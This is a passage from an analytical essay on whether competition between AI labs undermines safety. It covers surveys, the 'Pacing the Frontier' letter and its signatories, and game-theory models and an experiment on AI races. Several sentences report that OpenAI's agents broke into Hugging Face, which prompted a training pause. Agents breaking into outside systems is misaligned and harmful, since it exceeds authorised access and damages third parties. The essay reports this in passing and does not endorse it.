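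Software also makes many mistakes about tone. Qi and colleagues checked ChatGPT's labels against 200 comments that two people had labelled, and it scored 0.7 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The two people often disagreed with each other too. Irony is a particular problem, because a program can easily label "Great, another chatbot" as praise. Alarm expressed calmly is just as hard to detect by counting emotional words. For example, a LessWrong user who writes "I put extinction at 20%" expresses extreme worry without an angry or frightened word.

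Finally, machines write some of the comments. Qi and colleagues removed bots by looking for repeated text. This catches old-fashioned spam but not comments from a language model that words each one differently. AI-written comments were a smaller problem in early 2023 than they are now. Hacker News bans them, but moderators can't reliably recognise them, so newer counts of forum opinion may partly measure what chatbots write.

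### AI researchers

Surveys avoid some of these problems because the people running them choose whom to ask. In October 2023, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, which was 13 years earlier than the estimate from a similar survey one year before.

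About two-thirds of the researchers AI Impacts surveyed thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but many of those same researchers also saw a serious chance of disaster. AI Impacts asked 1,321 of the researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The median answer was 5%, but a minority gave very high estimates, which raised the mean to 16.2%. The researchers also disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity.

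A self-selected audience can give a very different answer. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people at a Harvard event, asked nearly the same question before it started, gave a mean estimate of 50.5%. The wording was slightly different and AI had improved a lot since 2023, but much of the gap probably comes from who decided to attend. Estimating AI researchers' p(doom) from LessWrong threads would have the same problem.

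The AI Impacts figures are now three years old. AlexChalk asked for newer data on the EA Forum in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025). Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replied in July 2025 that results from a 2024 survey "should be out soon", but AI Impacts doesn't seem to have published them yet. Researchers' opinions have probably changed since the last published survey, because other experts' have. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly questions a panel of AI scientists, economists, people in the industry and forecasters with strong records. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in spring 2026 the panel expected AI to have a larger impact than it had expected in summer 2025.

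### Developers

Most programmers like AI tools but want to check the results. Stack Overflow (2026), the question-and-answer site for programmers, received 30,903 responses to its annual survey, but fewer than half of the respondents answered the questions about AI. Of those who did, 62% viewed using AI tools in their work favourably and 22% unfavourably. They described their trust in the tools' output as follows.

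| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Trust it when the output is easy to verify | 48% |
| Trust it for many tasks, but not for important decisions | 16% |
| Trust it for low-risk tasks only | 16% |
| Don't trust it for most tasks | 12% |
| Trust it for many tasks, including important decisions | 7% |

In 2025, Stack Overflow asked developers whether they trusted the accuracy of AI tools; 46% distrusted it and 33% trusted it (Stack Overflow, 2025). In 2026, it added up every answer except outright distrust and "not sure", got 87%, and called this a huge increase on the year before. The comparison is misleading because the question had changed. A programmer who checks every line could have answered "distrust" in 2025 and "trust it when I can verify it" in 2026 without changing their mind. Trust has probably risen, since the tools are much better, but we can't tell from these surveys by how much.

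Developers' views of AI tools differ little with experience. In 2025, 60% of developers with more than ten years' experience were favourable to the tools, compared with 63% of those in their first five years. Views differ more with how often people use AI. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), the favourable share rises to 71% among people who use it every day. This doesn't show that using AI makes people favour it, because people who like a tool tend to use it more.

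Our World in Data points out that Stack Overflow's respondents are not a random sample, because frequent visitors to the site are more likely to see the survey. Many programmers now ask a chatbot instead of visiting Stack Overflow, so the survey may miss some of AI's keenest users.

Another survey, State of Devs, found programmers more evenly split. It ran from July to September 2026, and 4,866 people answered its question about AI. The counts in *C'est une période incertaine pour les développeurs* (2026) come to 50% positive, 39% negative and 11% neutral, although the article gives the negative share as 42%. The article calls these reactions very polarised, but only 3% chose the most positive answer and 6% the most negative. Most chose an answer in between, which is hard to guess from the comments in r/aiwars.

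### The public

Most Americans think AI is moving too fast. In an Associated Press-NORC poll in October 2026, 64% of US adults said so, while 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it too slow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). The share was almost the same eight months earlier, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, when 63% chose "too quickly" and 2% "too slowly" in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026).

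Pollsters asked the public about the speed of AI development, and 64% wanted it to slow down, while 62% of developers told Stack Overflow they liked AI tools at work. These results don't show that technologists and the public disagree, because the same person can enjoy using a coding agent and still want the companies to slow down. Members of the public also hold mixed views. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), more workers expected AI to make their jobs easier than harder, even though they tended to think it would reduce the number of jobs. A fair comparison would require programmers' answers to the question the public was asked, which neither developer survey reports.

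The public's answers about competition in AI depend on how pollsters ask the question. CBS News found that most Americans wanted AI development to slow down but also thought the United States must develop it faster than China. These wishes conflict unless China slows down too. When Fox News made voters choose in December 2025 (*Voters say go slow on AI development*), about 80% preferred careful development and 20% preferred moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China. In the AP-NORC poll, about 80% thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half said the same about competing with China.

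No study seems to have measured how many technologists worry that competition undermines safety. Among studies of forum text, *Learning to Classify Morals and Conventions* (Solans, Tauchmann and colleagues, 2020) came closest. The researchers trained software to sort sentences, including some from the Reddit forum r/artificial, by the kind of value the writer appealed to. One category covered competition, consumer choice and profit, so it could include both a sentence welcoming cheaper AI and one warning about a dangerous race. The worry may be widespread among technologists or just common among the people who post about AI most often.

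## What is the claim that competition undermines safety?

People who blame competition for unsafe AI often skip some of the steps. In full, the argument goes like this:

1. A company or country gains a great deal by being the first to build much better AI.
2. Safety work takes time, money, computing power and skilled people that could have gone into getting there sooner.
3. If an unsafe AI does harm, much of the harm falls on people outside the organisation that built it.
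4. No company or country can rely on its rivals to hold back.
5. Each of them therefore does less safety work than they would all choose if they could decide together.

Suppose two labs would both like to test each new model for six months. If one does and the other tests for only a month, the careful lab loses customers and the public still gets a badly tested model. So both test for a month, though neither wanted to. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma because each lab does better by cutting its testing short whatever the other does, yet both would prefer that neither did. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) uses the same term for the labs' position.

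Critics can dispute every step of this argument, starting with the rewards for being first. Conn (2017), in *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?*, quotes Elon Musk's warning that competitors "will crush you" if you stay out of the race. But Anthropic and Google caught up with OpenAI even though it released ChatGPT well before its rivals had anything similar on the market. People who expect recursive self-improvement answer that a lead would matter far more once AI can improve itself, because the leader would keep pulling away.

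Safety work may also pay for itself. John Havens of the IEEE, an engineers' association, told Conn that a company that cuts corners on safety gives up the chance to make a better product. He is right about some kinds of safety work. Customers don't want a coding agent that deletes their files, so competition should push labs to prevent that. But customers won't notice whether a lab has checked that its model can't help someone make a biological weapon. Competition could easily increase the first kind of work while reducing the second.

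A monopoly would also spend too little on safety if other people bore the damage, so harm to outsiders is not by itself an argument against competition. But competition gives a lab more to lose by being cautious. A monopoly that waits six months loses six months' income, whereas a lab with close rivals may lose its customers, investors and best researchers for good.

### Three versions of the claim

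The weak version is that competition reduces safety work somewhat. Even people who think the labs do plenty of safety work could accept this. It would be false if labs with close rivals did as much safety work as they would without them. Nobody can observe what those labs would do without rivals, but we can look for indirect evidence, such as whether labs shorten their tests when a competitor is about to release a model. If they test for just as long, or test more to win over cautious customers, that is evidence against even the weak version.

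According to the middle version, competition pushes safety work below the level that the labs themselves think prudent. To test this, we need to know what that level is, and the labs' safety frameworks, internal memos and employees' testimony are guides to it. The middle version would look wrong if labs kept to their own standards when doing so was expensive, or if their leaders admitted in private that they would change nothing if their rivals vanished. It would also look wrong if the shortage of safety work had another cause, such as safety teams having all the money and computers they wanted but few good ideas for using them.

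The strong version of the claim is that no lab can hold back without falling behind. A single clear counterexample would refute it, and OpenAI may have supplied a small one. According to Axios, Altman said the Hugging Face break-in forced the company to pause its own model training. OpenAI is still one of the leading labs. A defender could reply that this was an emergency, and that no lab would hold back for a year because of a suspicion. That may well be true, but it is a more modest claim. Anyone who believes the strong version should say beforehand how much restraint would disprove it, because otherwise they can dismiss every example as too small.

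People often give evidence for the weak version of the claim and then propose remedies that only the strong version would justify, so it matters which is true. If rivalry shortens each model's testing by two weeks, a determined chief executive can restore that time, but there is little point in appealing to chief executives if no lab can hold back and stay competitive.

### Greed, disbelief and speed

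The claim is that competition pushes AI developers to cut corners on safety, whether or not they are greedy. The psychologist Joshua Greene told Conn that cutting corners on safety was "really just an act of selfishness", and that the only reason to do it was to get more than your share of the benefits. But some people race because they are afraid of who will win if they don't. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quotes the email that led to OpenAI's founding, in which Altman wrote that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". Whatever Altman's motives were, an unselfish person could have reasoned the same way and joined the race. Better managers might solve a problem caused by greed, but if competition is the cause, they will face the same pressure as the old ones.

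The claim also differs from saying that AI companies don't believe in the danger. A company that thinks AI is harmless will do little safety work with or without rivals, so it needs evidence of the danger rather than an agreement with competitors. A company could also believe in the danger but misjudge its own interests. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026), argues that the labs are "all massively underinvesting" in safety and that spending more would serve even their selfish interests. If he is right, each lab could fix much of the problem on its own.

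Finally, many people think AI is moving too fast for society, whoever builds it. Even a company with no competitors could put people out of work faster than governments could respond. Competition probably speeds up AI development, so this worry often goes together with the worry about competition, but ending competition would not necessarily slow AI down enough.

One way to tell these claims apart is to imagine that a lab's rivals disappeared. If the lab had been skimping on safety because of them, it would start to take more care, but if it was greedy or didn't believe in the danger, it would carry on much as before.

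### From Vinge to the 2023 pause letter

Vernor Vinge made a version of the argument decades before frontier labs existed. He presented *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) at a NASA-sponsored symposium and predicted that superhuman intelligence would arrive between 2005 and 2030. He thought nobody could prevent it. He argued that all advances in automation bring such economic and military advantages that a law against them "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

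Vinge also argued that competition would make the machines themselves more dangerous. One proposal at the time was to build strict rules of conduct into them. He expected that any rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less capable than one without them, so competitors would choose the machine without the rules. This is the same idea as the second step of the argument above, except that safety makes the product weaker instead of delaying it.

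Vernor Vinge went too far when he wrote that progress would continue even if every government in the world understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it". Governments that afraid would have a strong reason to agree on a ban and to check that the others were keeping to it, a possibility he didn't discuss.

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, wrote about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics, including intelligent machines, in his essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" (Joy, 2000). He pointed out that governments had developed nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, mostly in their own laboratories, whereas companies were developing the new technologies under the "competitive pressures" of global capitalism. He thought an arms race was perhaps the greatest risk, because it is very hard to stop once it has started.

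Joy's answer was "relinquishment", giving up the most dangerous lines of research. He was encouraged by the United States' decision to abandon biological weapons unilaterally. He admitted that checking compliance would be harder than with nuclear weapons, since inspectors would have to look inside ordinary businesses that want to protect their trade secrets, but he thought it possible. He was less hopeful in a telephone interview, reproduced on the website of the farm-policy institute IATP, where he doubted that anyone could control commercial development.

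Other technologists soon objected. *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), published on the Extropians' website that May, called his ideas about relinquishment unrealistic. The inventor Ray Kurzweil thought the technologies were inevitable and recommended ethical guidelines and oversight instead (Kurzweil, 2000). People still make both replies today, though they often point to competition from China rather than calling the technologies inevitable.

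By 2017 the worry had become respectable among AI researchers. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, held a conference at Asilomar in California and drew up 23 principles with the attendees. The fifth of the *Asilomar AI Principles* (Future of Life Institute, 2017) reads: "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards." It doesn't specify how teams should cooperate, or what a team should do if the others won't. The AI professor Susan Craw said the principle would be difficult to police, except by people accepting it.

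In its 2018 charter, OpenAI wrote that it was worried about a race "without time for adequate safety precautions" in the last stages before AGI. If a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to AGI first, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It said a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

OpenAI's promise to step aside for a rival was unusual for any organisation, but it was easy to get out of. OpenAI would judge for itself whether the rival was close enough and careful enough. It also wrote in the same charter that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI to have any influence, so it was committing itself to the race it worried about. And the promise works best if one project is clearly ahead. When several labs are within a few months of each other, each can reasonably think that another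 should step aside.

In 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* still cited the clause as one of the ways the company had arranged its incentives to produce a good outcome. The principles it published in April 2026 no longer mention stepping aside for a rival, according to index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*. A promise isn't worth much if it is dropped as the event it was meant for gets closer. The middle version of the claim would predict this change, although a company that had simply become greedier might have done the same.

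On 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The letter, which collected 31,810 signatures, described the labs as being in an out-of-control race and called for governments to step in if they didn't stop quickly. None of the labs stopped, and Musk, who had signed the letter, announced his own AI company, xAI, that July. He may have wanted time to catch up, but he may also have wanted everyone to pause and still preferred racing to pausing alone, which is what the argument predicts.

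### "Pacing the Frontier"

The fullest recent statement of the argument is *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which employees of several AI companies published on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI's abilities might then grow faster than people's capacity to understand or control them. They argued that the world might therefore need more time, but that "intense competitive pressure" discourages companies and countries from slowing down alone, and nobody has the tools to slow everyone down together.

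The letter asks only that the US government "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" that are "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet, as Stan (2026) noted in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. *AI行业超千人联名请愿，请求美国政府建立AI发展速度调控机制* (2026), a report on the Chinese technology news site Huxiu, contrasts the letter with 2023, when outsiders demanded an immediate stop. This time, insiders wanted the tools for slowing down to be built before anyone needed them.

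Some reporters made the letter sound stronger than it is. According to Axios, the signatories acknowledged that no lab "can afford to step off the gas" alone. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* summarised their argument as saying that no company or country can slow things down alone. That is close to the strong version of the claim. The letter mentions only intense pressure, which a lab might resist to its own disadvantage. It also doesn't say that any lab is doing too little safety work now.

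Nate Soares of MIRI thought the letter was too mild. In comments that Mowshowitz reprinted, he complained that its phrase about addressing "emerging risks" could mean anything from today's security failures to the replacement of humanity, and he would have preferred wording about stopping instead of pacing. Mowshowitz agreed that the letter was vague but thought this was deliberate and wise, since a blunter letter would have lost many signatures. He is probably right, but the vagueness means we can't tell from a signature how worried the person is, or about what.

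### Who signed it

A copy of *Pacing the Frontier* that the GitHub user akrolsmir made on 28 July 2026 lists 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic employees account for 533 of the signatures, OpenAI employees for 330, Google employees for 191 and Meta employees for 62. The named signatories include Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Evan Hubinger, and Jacob Coxon, then still at Anthropic. Some signatories are recruiters and salespeople rather than researchers.

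The signers were self-selected, and most of their colleagues didn't sign. That evening, Andrew Trask estimated the percentages of employees who had signed, using LinkedIn for the number of employees, and Mowshowitz reprinted his estimates.

| Company | Signatures | Employees | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

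The Google figure is probably too high, because the signatures came from all over Google while the employee count appears to be Google DeepMind's alone. A low share doesn't mean that the other employees disagreed. The letter was only hours old, and some of them may not have seen it or may dislike petitions. The 1,134 signatures show that many people in the labs share the worry, but not what proportion do, so the letter shouldn't be quoted as the opinion of AI researchers in general.

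Employees at Anthropic and OpenAI could sign without defying their employers, because both companies endorsed the letter. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped to shape its language, according to Axios. Google told Bloomberg only that it was committed to developing AI safely (Metz and Ghaffary, *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*). Meta's employees had the most to lose by signing, because their chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published a post the same day arguing that preaching AI doom and centralising control was the greater danger, as Huxiu reported. Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, still signed the letter.

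### What the signatories wrote

Of the 70 signatories in akrolsmir's copy who left comments, only about 20 mentioned competition, a race or commercial pressure. Most of the others wrote that AI was moving very fast, that the dangers were serious or that countries should work together. Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, wrote that safety teams had to "sprint to prevent new risks to society every few months", which would be a problem even if there were only one lab.

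A few blamed commercial pressure directly. Jon Wolverton, a software engineer at Google, felt the labs were "constrained by competition to minimize their work on catastrophic risks", although most of the industry's leaders thought things could well go terribly wrong. His view is almost exactly the middle version of the claim. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic had seen the pace of AI pressure labs to cut corners. Grace Atwood, also of Anthropic, wrote that safety got a moment's attention before "it's right back to the race again". Swante Scholz of Google worried that the company was contributing to the race.

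These comments deserve some weight because the people who wrote them work inside the labs. But none of the comments described a test that a lab skipped or a release that it rushed, and Wolverton's began with "It feels like". The comments are a good reason to look for such cases.

Others were more afraid of competition between countries. Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI, thought American labs could coordinate fairly easily and that an arms race with China was a much larger threat. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, feared a race to the bottom in which "no nation will win, and we will all lose together". Dylan Moore, on OpenAI's robotics team, signed the same letter as Zhao but had nearly the opposite fear, that of losing to China. Moore wanted the United States to keep its lead and not slow down while its competitors advanced.

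Robert O'Callahan, a Google engineer who signed, answered the objection about China at greater length in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (O'Callahan, 2026). He argued that the Chinese government has as much interest as anyone in keeping control of AI, so there is no need to assume that its talk of safety is insincere. He also thought it easier for Americans to trust Chinese labs than for the Chinese to trust American ones, because Chinese labs publish their models' weights and everyone would notice if they stopped. The first point is good, but the second is weaker, since a lab could keep publishing its ordinary models while secretly training a better one.

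A third group of comments was about the lack of a way to coordinate. Saul Reynolds-Haertle of Anthropic wrote that a slowdown had to be global and that "right now we have no way to do that". Stephanie Chan of Google pointed to competition and to antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. Jeff Klingner, also of Google, thought the obstacle was that people didn't know one another's views. He thought coordination would become possible once everyone in the labs, in China and in the United States could see that the others also wanted to slow down.

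Klingner's view is more hopeful than it may seem. In a stag hunt, each player does best by cooperating as long as the other cooperates too, so learning that your rival would also like a truce helps a great deal. In a prisoner's dilemma, that knowledge doesn't help, because you still do better by breaking the truce.

Several signatories were hesitant. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that pacing AI would be extremely difficult and could do more harm than good, but he preferred a careful plan to one improvised in a crisis. Dawn Song of Meta called pacing a "heavy-handed and potentially extreme measure" that might never be necessary. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI didn't know what form the tools should take and hoped they wouldn't be excessive, and Lauren Deason of Meta wanted to know what "pacing" meant. Hadfield had seen the pressure to cut corners but did not think AI was yet moving dangerously fast.

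Some of them feared that the proposed remedies would cause harm. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI signed but said he firmly opposed regulatory capture and was deeply wary of governments having powerful AI. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines, a smaller AI company, objected that many plans for a pause would give a few people control of AI. Brandon Houghton of OpenAI warned that if the rules covered only models sold to the public, companies would keep their most advanced systems private, where outsiders couldn't examine them.

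Very few of the 70 asked their own employers to do anything. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted labs to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved, and Atwood wanted the industry to move more of its effort into safety research. The others mostly looked to governments. That makes sense if the strong version of the claim is true and competition prevents any lab from exercising restraint. If one of the weaker versions is true, the signatories could also have asked for longer tests and bigger safety teams at their own companies.

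## Do models and experiments support the claim?

Game theorists and economists have turned the argument about competition into mathematical models, and two researchers have tested a simple AI race on paid volunteers. A model can show how much danger its assumptions imply, and how much the result changes if one of them is wrong. It can't show what OpenAI or Google does, because its results follow from those assumptions.

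### "Racing to the Precipice"

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, described one of the first formal models of an AI race, and economists still cite it. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, as follows:

1. Each team has a capability, c, which chance sets anywhere between 0 and a maximum, µ.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
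3. Safety slows a team down, so its score is c − s. The team with the highest score builds its AI first.
4. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions make no difference.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. When e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The larger the maximum capability, µ, the more teams tend to differ in ability, and the less likely it is that skimping on safety will change who wins.

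In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose that one of n teams reduces its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of letting a rival win is worth s × e. But the team would have won one race in n anyway, and those wins are now riskier, which costs it ε/n. It has no reason to change its safety level when the gain equals the cost, which happens at s = µ/(en). The probability of disaster is therefore

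1 − µ/(en)

as long as µ is smaller than en. If µ is larger than that, every team chooses complete safety and the risk is zero.

When there are two teams and µ and e both equal 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, so the chance of disaster is 50%. Both teams would prefer that they both choose complete safety, because each would then have a 50% chance of building a successful AI instead of 25%. But if one team chose complete safety, the other would gain by taking slightly less care. With five teams, the chance of disaster rises to 80%.

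If enmity (e) falls from 1 to 0.5, the risk falls from 50% to zero with two teams and from 80% to 60% with five.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that knowledge makes the race more dangerous. The figures below are for two teams, with µ at 2 and enmity at 1.

| What the teams know | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| Nothing about anyone's capability | 0% |
| Their own capability only | 33% |
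| Everyone's capability | 42% |

A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks with safety. If every team's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, but it has to cut safety whenever the second team is close behind. Teams that don't know anyone's capability, including their own, can't react to being weak or to having a close rival.

However, adding competitors can make the race safer when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. With enmity at 0.5 and µ at 5, for example, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1.3%, because the best of five teams is less likely to be a weak one that needs to gamble.

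The model shows that the argument from competition is consistent, and that sensible people could race towards a disaster none of them wants. It doesn't show that competition is the main cause of danger in real life, because Armstrong and colleagues assumed that it was. In the model, a team with no rivals would choose complete safety, which a real monopoly might not, and there are no customers who might reward a safer product.

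Even so, competition in this model is sometimes harmless. When cutting corners gains a team very little, no team cuts them, however many prizes there are for being first. So the time a lab saves by doing less safety work matters at least as much as the number of its rivals.

### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

Two publications from RAND, an American research organisation, describe the race to AGI as a prisoner's dilemma: *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, and *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Root (2026). Root starts with a single round of the game between the United States and China. Both economies would grow most if the countries cooperated, but Root finds that they end up sabotaging each other.

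If the comparison is right, a promise to slow down is worth little unless someone can enforce it. Katja Grace of AI Impacts has disputed the comparison for years. In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), she argues that going fast isn't clearly good even for a selfish competitor because, as she wrote in an earlier essay for *Time*, "the winner may be advanced AI itself".

A short calculation, which a philosophy teacher posted on the EA Forum in August 2026, shows when Grace is right. Two sides each choose whether to build superintelligence or pause. Winning is worth W, losing is worth −W, and doom is worth D, a negative number. If both pause, nothing changes, so each gets 0. Let q be the probability that the winner's AI is misaligned, which means doom for everyone. If both sides build, each has an even chance of winning, so the possible gain and loss cancel out and only the risk of doom remains.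 One side's payoffs are then:

| | The rival pauses | The rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0 | −(1 − q)W + qD |
| Build | (1 − q)W + qD | qD |

When the rival builds, building is always better than pausing, because the risk of doom is the same either way and building offers a chance to win. When the rival pauses, building is better only if (1 − q)W + qD is more than 0, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. If q is higher than W/(W − D), pausing with the rival is better, and the game is a stag hunt.

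The threshold depends on how bad doom is compared with how good winning is. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good (D = −9W), the game becomes a stag hunt once q exceeds 10%. If doom is 99 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1%. Someone who thinks losing control of AI would end humanity should find the second ratio at least as reasonable as the first.

Katzke and Futerman (2025) reach a similar conclusion about countries with a different argument. They argue that racing to build superintelligence is extremely dangerous for any country that joins the race, because it could lead to war or loss of control. They base this on the same assumptions usually used to justify racing, which are that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that governments care most about survival. They call the situation a trust dilemma. *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay from the Chair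 Ethics and AI at KU Leuven in Belgium, also argues that a moratorium can be in a country's own interest, but leaves open whether the conditions for that exist today.

#### The trust that a pause needs

A stag hunt can still end in a race. Let W be 1, D be −9 and q be 20%. A side that pauses gets 0 if its rival also pauses and −2.6 if the rival builds. A side that builds gets −1 if the rival pauses and −1.8 if the rival also builds. Pausing has the higher expected payoff only if the chance that the rival pauses is above about 44%. Below that, a sensible government or company would build despite believing that the chance of doom was 20%.

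The trust needed falls as the danger rises. These are the figures for other values of q, with W and D as before:

| Chance that the winner's AI is misaligned | How likely the rival must be to pause |
|---|---|
| 5% | Pausing never pays |
| 12% | 81% |
| 20% | 44% |
| 30% | 26% |
| 50% | 11% |

An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that countries will race even if catastrophe is likely, because they think certain defeat would be worse. In this game, that is true for a country that feels sure its rival will build. Fear of defeat also raises the confidence a country needs before it pauses. If losing were three times as bad as winning is good, the rival would have to be 62% likely to pause, instead of 44%, for pausing to be the better choice. But the game would still become a stag hunt at 10%, because a side that builds against a pausing rival won't lose to it.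 However much two countries fear defeat, each could still prefer to pause if it was confident that the other would.

#### When the two sides disagree about the danger

So far both sides have agreed on q. Suppose instead that one side puts q at 20% and the other at 5%, with W and D unchanged. The optimistic side expects to gain 0.5 by building while its rival pauses, so it builds whatever its rival does. The worried side can see this and expects −2.6 if it pauses and −1.8 if it builds, so it builds too. Both would have preferred a joint pause to both building, but one optimist is enough to prevent it unless somebody can enforce an agreement.

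Disagreements of this size are common. If the answers to AI Impacts' 2023 survey were estimates of q, the median researcher, at 5%, would be in a prisoner's dilemma, and the more worried minority would be in a stag hunt. Jeff Klingner hopes that people could coordinate once they knew one another's views, but this would work only if they were worried enough. If one side learned that the other put the danger at 5%, it would have less reason to pause than before.

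#### If racing makes AI more dangerous

The calculation treats q as fixed, which assumes that an AI built in a desperate race is no more likely to be misaligned than one that a single builder develops at leisure. It therefore can't show whether competition undermines safety. Grace's essay in Time lists how much going slower improves safety among the factors that could change the game, and this factor changes the game modeled here a lot.

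Suppose that q is 20% when one side builds alone but 30% when both race. If the rival builds, joining the race is now worth −2.7 and staying out is worth −2.6, so pausing is the better choice whatever the rival does. The more danger racing adds, the weaker the selfish reason to join. People who say that racing is terribly dangerous and that their own country must race anyway should explain which number they disagree with. They might reasonably answer that a lone builder wouldn't slow down, because it would fear that its rival had only pretended to stop.

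### An experiment with pairs of players

People don't always do what game theory recommends. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) analysed the choices of 338 people who competed in pairs in a short online race, each playing the role of a company.

In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe 1.5 steps. Unsafe also paid better straight away. If both players chose it, they got two units each, compared with one each if both chose Safe. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. When the game ended, the player who had gone further won 100 units, worth £2, or the two shared the prize if they were level.

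A winner who had chosen Unsafe might suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, for a player who had chosen Unsafe every time, and half that for a player who had chosen it half the time.

Over nine rounds, the expected length of the game, two players who always chose Safe would earn 59 units each. Two who always chose Unsafe could expect about 61 units each in the 10% group, but only 27 in the 60% group and 7 in the 90% group. It was therefore fairly sensible for both players to choose Unsafe in the 10% group, but disastrous in the 90% group. Still, the temptation to choose Unsafe was strong in every group. Even in the 90% group, a player who chose Unsafe just once against someone who always chose Safe could expect about 99 units.

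Players chose Unsafe 64% of the time in the 10% group and 56% of the time in each of the other groups. Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han publicly recorded two main predictions: that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that a person's general willingness to gamble would predict how often they chose Unsafe. Neither prediction came true. The researchers added the 10% group after seeing that people weren't behaving as expected.

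The researchers then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that players tended to choose Unsafe after their rival had. For a player who had just chosen Safe, a rival's Unsafe move nearly doubled the odds of choosing Unsafe next. This fits the idea that cutting corners spreads from one competitor to another.

This finding is weaker evidence than it looks, because searching data for patterns after the main predictions fail often turns up patterns that arose by chance. In the statistical model the researchers had planned in advance, which allowed for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, the estimated effect was less than half as large and narrowly missed the usual standard of significance (p = 0.057).

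The evidence for the finding behind the paper's title, that falling behind makes people reckless, is weaker still. Fernández Domingos and Han ran two full versions of their main analysis. Being behind significantly predicted Unsafe choices in the version that accounted for each player's first move (p = 0.048), but not in the other (p = 0.113). The significant result applied only when both players had chosen Safe in the previous round. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, those further ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again.

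The experiment also had no group that played without a rival. Everyone competed under the same rules, so we can't tell whether competition made players less careful than they would have been alone. A future study could offer some players the same risks but a fixed prize for reaching a certain point.

Finally, a setback cost only the winner money, whereas the argument about AI depends on harm to other people. Players might have taken even more risks if a rival had shared the loss, or they might have felt guilty and taken fewer. In a shared disaster, losing the race also wouldn't protect a player from a rival's recklessness.

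### How much does rivalry speed things up?

In 2026, several economists published models of AI races in which a disaster hurts every competitor. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that each improve a technology until they decide to stop for good. Each firm earns more as its own technology improves and less as its rival's does. The more advanced firm's progress creates the risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. Once both have stopped, the risk disappears and both keep earning money from what they have built.

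Fudenberg and Koh prove that if each firm can see immediately when the other stops, the technology ends up between two points. The lower point is where a firm would stop if its rival had never made any progress. The upper point is where two equally advanced firms would stop if each kept wrongly believing that the other was about to stop.

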